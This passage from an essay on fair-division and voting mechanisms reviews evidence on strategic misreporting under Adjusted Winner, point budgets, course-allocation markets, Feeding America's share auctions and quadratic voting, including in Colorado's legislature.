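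A total of 62 means that each person gets 62% of what having everything would be worth to them, not that they benefit equally. Ann and Ben would each have 100 points even if losing everything would ruin Ben but only annoy Ann. Unlike Nash's bargaining solution, the procedure doesn't depend on what either would have if they couldn't agree.

If Ann knows Ben's points, she can report 31 for the cottage, 21 for the boat and 48 for the piano. She still wins the cottage and the boat, but she seems to have 52 points to his 50, so she gives up only 3% of the cottage. Ben gets at least 50 by his own points, because the procedure always gives each person at least half of their reported total. If he knows Ann's points, he can do the same by reporting 48, 29 and 23.

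| Who shades their report | Ann's true total | Ben's true total |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Only Ann | 78.4 | 51.0 |
| Only Ben | 51.0 | 69.3 |
| Both | 37.4 | 38.4 |

If both do this, each expecting the other to be honest, Ann wins the piano and Ben wins the cottage, and both would have done better with a coin toss for everything.

Aziz and colleagues prove that, with the usual ways of breaking ties, there may be no equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports that neither person would want to change. There is always a pair very close to an equilibrium, though, in which one person is honest and the other reports almost the same numbers. With a better tie-breaking rule, exact equilibria always exist. Judged by people's true values, they are efficient and envy-free, and the two people's totals add up to at least three quarters of the largest possible sum. But people who don't know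 each other's values may not find these equilibria.

### Honesty declines with practice

Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2009) note in *A Simple Mechanism for Resolving Conflict* that people misreported their values in earlier experiments on fair division. In one test of Adjusted Winner with two goods, players who knew they had different favourites misreported dramatically, yet nearly all the results were efficient and free of envy. When players knew each other's preferences and wanted the same good most, only a third of the results were free of envy.

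Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer ran an experiment on disputes that one side has to win outright. Two people disagreed about every issue, and each had six votes to distribute. Whoever put more votes on an issue won it, and a coin toss settled ties. The experiment had 162 participants at Universitat Pompeu Fabra, in nine sessions of 18. Each session used two, three or six issues and lasted 50 rounds, with random partners. In every round, each person's issues were worth a total of 600 euro cents to them.

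With two issues, the best strategy is to put all six votes on the issue one values more, as with other fixed totals. Participants did this 40% of the time in the first round and almost 90% in the last.

Their combined earnings were still close to the maximum. Most of the gain came from people giving at least as many votes to issues they valued more, which they can do even while exaggerating wildly. The votes therefore showed which issue someone cared about more, but not by how much.

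The experimenters made people's utilities comparable by giving everyone the same 600 cents, so we can't infer anything from the result about disputes in which one side has more at stake.

*An Experimental Comparison Between Free Negotiation and a Multi-issue Point Mechanism* compared points with ordinary bargaining. It found that people did about equally well under both but agreed faster with points. Bargaining's disadvantage was largest when the conflict was greatest.

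### Buying courses with artificial money

Universities have to share out places in popular courses without selling them to the richest students. In 1979, Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed a market for problems like this, in which everyone gets the same amount of artificial money and uses it to buy chances of getting a place.

Suppose courses X, Y and Z have one place each, and Ann, Ben and Cara all like X best and Z least. On a scale where X is worth 1 and Z is worth 0, Y is worth 0.2 to Ann and Ben and 0.8 to Cara. Assigning the places at random would give Ann and Ben 0.4 each on average and Cara 0.6. Now suppose each person gets 100 tokens, and a guaranteed place costs 200 tokens in X, 100 in Y and nothing in Z. Cara buys Y. Ann and Ben each buy a 50% chance of X and take Z otherwise. These purchases fill every place, and the averages rise to 0.5 each for Ann and Ben and 0.8 for Cara.

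Because the budgets are equal, the market responds only to how much Cara values each course relative to the others, not to how much she cares overall.

Many business schools have used a cruder system, in which students bid points for courses and software processes the bids from highest to lowest. Aradhna Krishna and Utku Ünver (2008) studied such a system at the University of Michigan. The software used bids as a measure of students' preferences, although students also bid high on a course because they expected it to require a high bid.

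Suppose Ann prefers X to Y, and the two courses meet at the same time. She expects to need 10 points for X and 60 for Y, so she bids 20 for X and, as a fallback, 80 for Y. The software processes her bid for Y first and enrols her, then rejects her bid for X because the courses clash, even though 20 points would have been enough. In field and laboratory studies, Krishna and Ünver found that allocations were much better when students were asked to rank the courses separately from bidding on them.

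Harvard Business School asked students to rank courses instead of bidding points. A computer then went through the class repeatedly, giving each student one course at a time. Eric Budish and Estelle Cantillon (2012) found that students moved popular courses up their lists, expecting to get the less popular ones later, and that this made students worse off overall. But the system still worked better than having students choose their whole schedules one after another in a random order, even though nobody gains by lying under that rule.

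The Wharton School later adopted a mechanism closer to Hylland and Zeckhauser's. Students report how much they value each course, and a computer gives them nearly equal budgets of artificial money. It then looks for prices at which the courses roughly fill up when each student gets the best schedule they can afford, according to their report. The budgets differ slightly because two students with identical tastes and budgets would always demand the same schedule, even if only one place were left. A single student in a large class hardly affects the prices, so they have little to gain from lying.

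Students might still describe their preferences badly. Budish and Judd Kessler tested this with Wharton students in *Can Market Participants Report Their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?*. The students reported their real preferences and then chose between pairs of complete schedules, so the researchers could check the reports against the choices. On the whole, students preferred the schedules from the new mechanism to those from Wharton's existing auction, and they envied each other less under the new mechanism.

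Their mistakes still did noticeable harm. Students had more trouble reporting how strongly they preferred one course to another than reporting which they preferred. So even a mechanism that removes the reason to lie about intensity relies on people knowing how strong their preferences are well enough to report them. It also gives a student who needs a course for a particular job the same budget as one who is merely curious about it.

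### Shares for food banks

Feeding America, a charity, distributes truckloads of donated food to regional food banks across the United States. Until 2005, it offered each load to the food bank furthest behind its target, which was based on its area's population and poverty. Food that a food bank refused still counted towards its target, and a pound of crisps counted as much as a pound of frozen chicken.

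*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2015) describes how Prendergast and others redesigned Feeding America's system for allocating food to food banks. A favourite complaint about the old system was that the Idaho Food Bank was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them. Food banks got an average of 80% of their food from other sources, and Feeding America knew little about that food.

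Selling the food would have shown what each food bank wanted, but food banks in the poorest areas might have been the least able to raise money. The designers chose an artificial currency called shares so that they could decide how much each food bank had to spend. Some directors disliked using a market, and one told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank."

Altmann, in *Choice by Design*, explains how the new arrangement, called the Choice System, works:

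1. Feeding America holds two rounds of auctions each weekday, for about 30 loads a day in total.
2. Food banks submit secret bids in shares. The highest bidder gets the load, pays its own bid and usually pays for transport.
3. Feeding America redistributes shares every night and gives more to food banks that serve more people in poverty.
4. Food banks can save their shares. Those with small allocations can also borrow without interest, and small food banks can bid together for a load.

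Bids can be negative, down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load nobody wants. About a third of loads go for zero or less. This helps Feeding America satisfy its donors, who want their surplus food removed quickly.

The system was still in use in late 2025. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) describes a bidder in Missouri who won a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares but did not get baby formula, which sold for about 40,000. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) notes that a market can't remove the scarcity.

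The bids understate how much food banks value the loads, because winners pay what they bid. A food bank that would give up 5,000 shares for a load should bid less than that, and only as much as it thinks it needs to beat the others. Altmann therefore had to use a model of how food banks bid to infer their values from their bids. His data cover 26,617 auctions and 165 food banks between January 2014 and October 2017.

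He then simulated the old queue with the same food banks. He estimates that the Choice System raised welfare as much as supplying 32.7% more food would have. On average, 87.9% of food banks were better off, and none was worse off by a statistically significant amount. Under the queue, food banks were about three times as willing to accept whatever they were offered, because they didn't know when the next offer would come.

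Letting food banks express how much they wanted each load accounted for 36% of the improvement, and offering many loads at once, so that they could see what was available before choosing, accounted for 48%. The estimated gain depends heavily on the model because nobody could observe what was in the warehouses. An earlier version of Altmann's paper put it at 17.1%.

The supply of food also grew, from about 250 million pounds a year to 350 million. Prendergast thinks it is hard to tell how much of this the new system caused. But supply rose by 50 million pounds in the first seven months, and 12 million of those came from food banks selling their own surplus for shares, which they couldn't do under the old system.

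A high bid shows that a food bank wants a load more than whatever else it could buy with those shares, but not that the people it serves are hungrier. Altmann attributes 93% of the otherwise unexplained variation in bids to changes in food banks' stocks, so a low bid may simply mean that the shelves are full. Feeding America compares the food banks' needs separately, when it uses poverty and population to set their budgets. That measure leaves out local donations, so a food bank near a cereal factory that donates generously can save its shares for better food, while one without such a donor has to spend them on filling its shelves.

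### Rationing strong preferences in the laboratory

Jackson and Sonnenschein's method limits how often people can claim to care strongly, instead of giving them points to divide. Engelmann and Grimm (2006), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints?*, tested it at Royal Holloway in England with pairs of people who always preferred different versions of a project. Each person was equally likely to have a weak preference, which made their preferred version worth 30p to them, or a strong one, which made it worth 60p. Each then reported a weak or strong preference. The stronger claim won, and ties were broken at random.

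In a single round, claiming a strong preference was always the best strategy. If both people claimed one, each earned 22.5p on average, compared with 26.25p if both were honest. In one version of the experiment, people could claim a strong preference in at most 20 of the 40 rounds. Other versions had no limit, but people met the same partners repeatedly or could choose their partners.

| Setting | Honest when weak | Honest when strong | Efficiency |
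|---|---|---|---|
| Random partners | 7% | 97% | 52% |
| Random partners, at most 20 strong claims | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Same partner throughout | 12% | 98% | 55% |
| Random partners within a group of four | 13% | 98% | 56% |
| Chosen partners within a group of four | 31% | 94% | 62% |

Efficiency is 100% if everyone is honest and 50% if everyone always claims a strong preference. The ration therefore achieved about three quarters of the possible efficiency gain. It also made people less honest about strong preferences, partly because some ran out of claims and others saved them for later rounds that might matter more.

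Long relationships did surprisingly little to reduce exaggeration, because a person who hears five strong claims in a row can't tell whether the partner is lying or cares strongly about all five projects. Letting people choose their partners helped somewhat, since two people who both saw the benefit of restraint could find each other.

The ration and the random-partner version had only 24 participants each, in three independent groups, but the difference between 7% and 86% is very large. This experiment is the clearest case here of a budget producing both honest reports and better outcomes. But the conditions were ideal. The experimenters knew that preferences would be strong half the time and set the ration to match, so nobody could argue for a larger one. The payoffs were also in pence, so a strong preference was worth the same 60p to everyone.

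### Quadratic votes on real issues

For *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) recruited 647 Californians through Mechanical Turk in 2016 and asked them about four proposed ballot measures, on bilingual classes, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public borrowing. Each person first said how they would vote, then divided 100 points among the measures to show how important each was to them.

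About half then voted under a simplified quadratic rule. They could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. Concentrating on one measure reduced a person's total weight from 4 to 2. Even so, 40% of people chose the single vote, although judging by their points only 24% should have.

The other half had one ordinary vote on each measure and a bonus vote to add to any of them, and 74% put the bonus on a measure they had rated most important. Neither rule gave a different result from a simple majority vote on any of the four measures. The immigration measure came closest to changing, losing by 136 to 130 in a simple count and by 124.6 to 124.4 in the quadratic one.

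To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from the responses to each rule. They scored each rule by the points on the winning side, on a scale where tossing a coin scores 0% and always choosing the side with more points scores 100%. Averaged over several assumptions about how people vote, the quadratic rule scored 98% and majority voting 94%. In the bonus vote sample, where majority voting had more room for improvement, the bonus vote averaged 85% and majority voting 71%. Neither difference in averages was statistically significant.

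The quadratic rule let a minority win at least one measure in about 30% of the samples. With the votes people actually cast, 36% of those samples had a lower total than under majority voting. The evidence therefore suggests that the quadratic rule gives slightly better outcomes on average, but has a good chance of giving a worse one in any particular election.

Respondents had little reason to lie about their 100 points, because the points didn't affect the vote. But the points show only how important the four measures were to each respondent relative to one another. A landlord who could lose a tenant and an undocumented worker who could lose a home might both put 70 points on immigration.

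### Colorado's secret tokens

In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which bills to fund. The Colorado Sun (2019) reports that more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for about $40 million. The year before, each member had cast 15 votes for 15 different bills, which left many bills with similar totals. This time members had tokens to spend on quadratic votes, which they cast anonymously on a computer.

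A bill on the gender pay gap came first. Chris Hansen, who ran the process, said it gave "a better signal with less noise" and that members hadn't simply put all their points on their own bills. But nobody knows what the same members would have chosen under another rule. Democrats in the state Senate ranked their favourite bills instead, and the senator in charge thought this was a simpler way to get a similar result.

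At least some of the votes seem to have been strategic. Proposals to legalise sports betting and to end taxpayer refunds permanently were among the most significant of the session but got relatively few votes. According to Hansen, members correctly saw no point in spending tokens on bills that would be funded anyway. This distortion is to be expected when people have more influence over some issues than others, and it means that a bill with a low total could be unpopular or could be one that everyone assumed would be funded. Party leaders also funded some low-ranking bills that they considered too important to drop.

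*Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, by RadicalxChange, the foundation that helped to run the vote, says that the method spread to further polls of legislators and to several state agencies between 2019 and 2023, and that leaders got clearer signals about priorities. The signals may have been clearer, but that isn't evidence that the resulting ranking was right, and giving each legislator equal tokens can't show that one district needs money more than another.

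A conservative group sued over the secrecy, and a Denver judge ruled that the anonymous votes broke the state's open-meetings law. The Colorado Sun reports that legislators could have kept quadratic voting by making their votes public. Public votes would have shown constituents what their representatives cared about most, but they would also have made vote-trading deals easier to enforce, because members could have checked whether colleagues had kept their promises. *The votes are in and here’s what Colorado lawmakers want to spend* (Goodland, 2024) reports that Democrats replaced the system with a new process that April.
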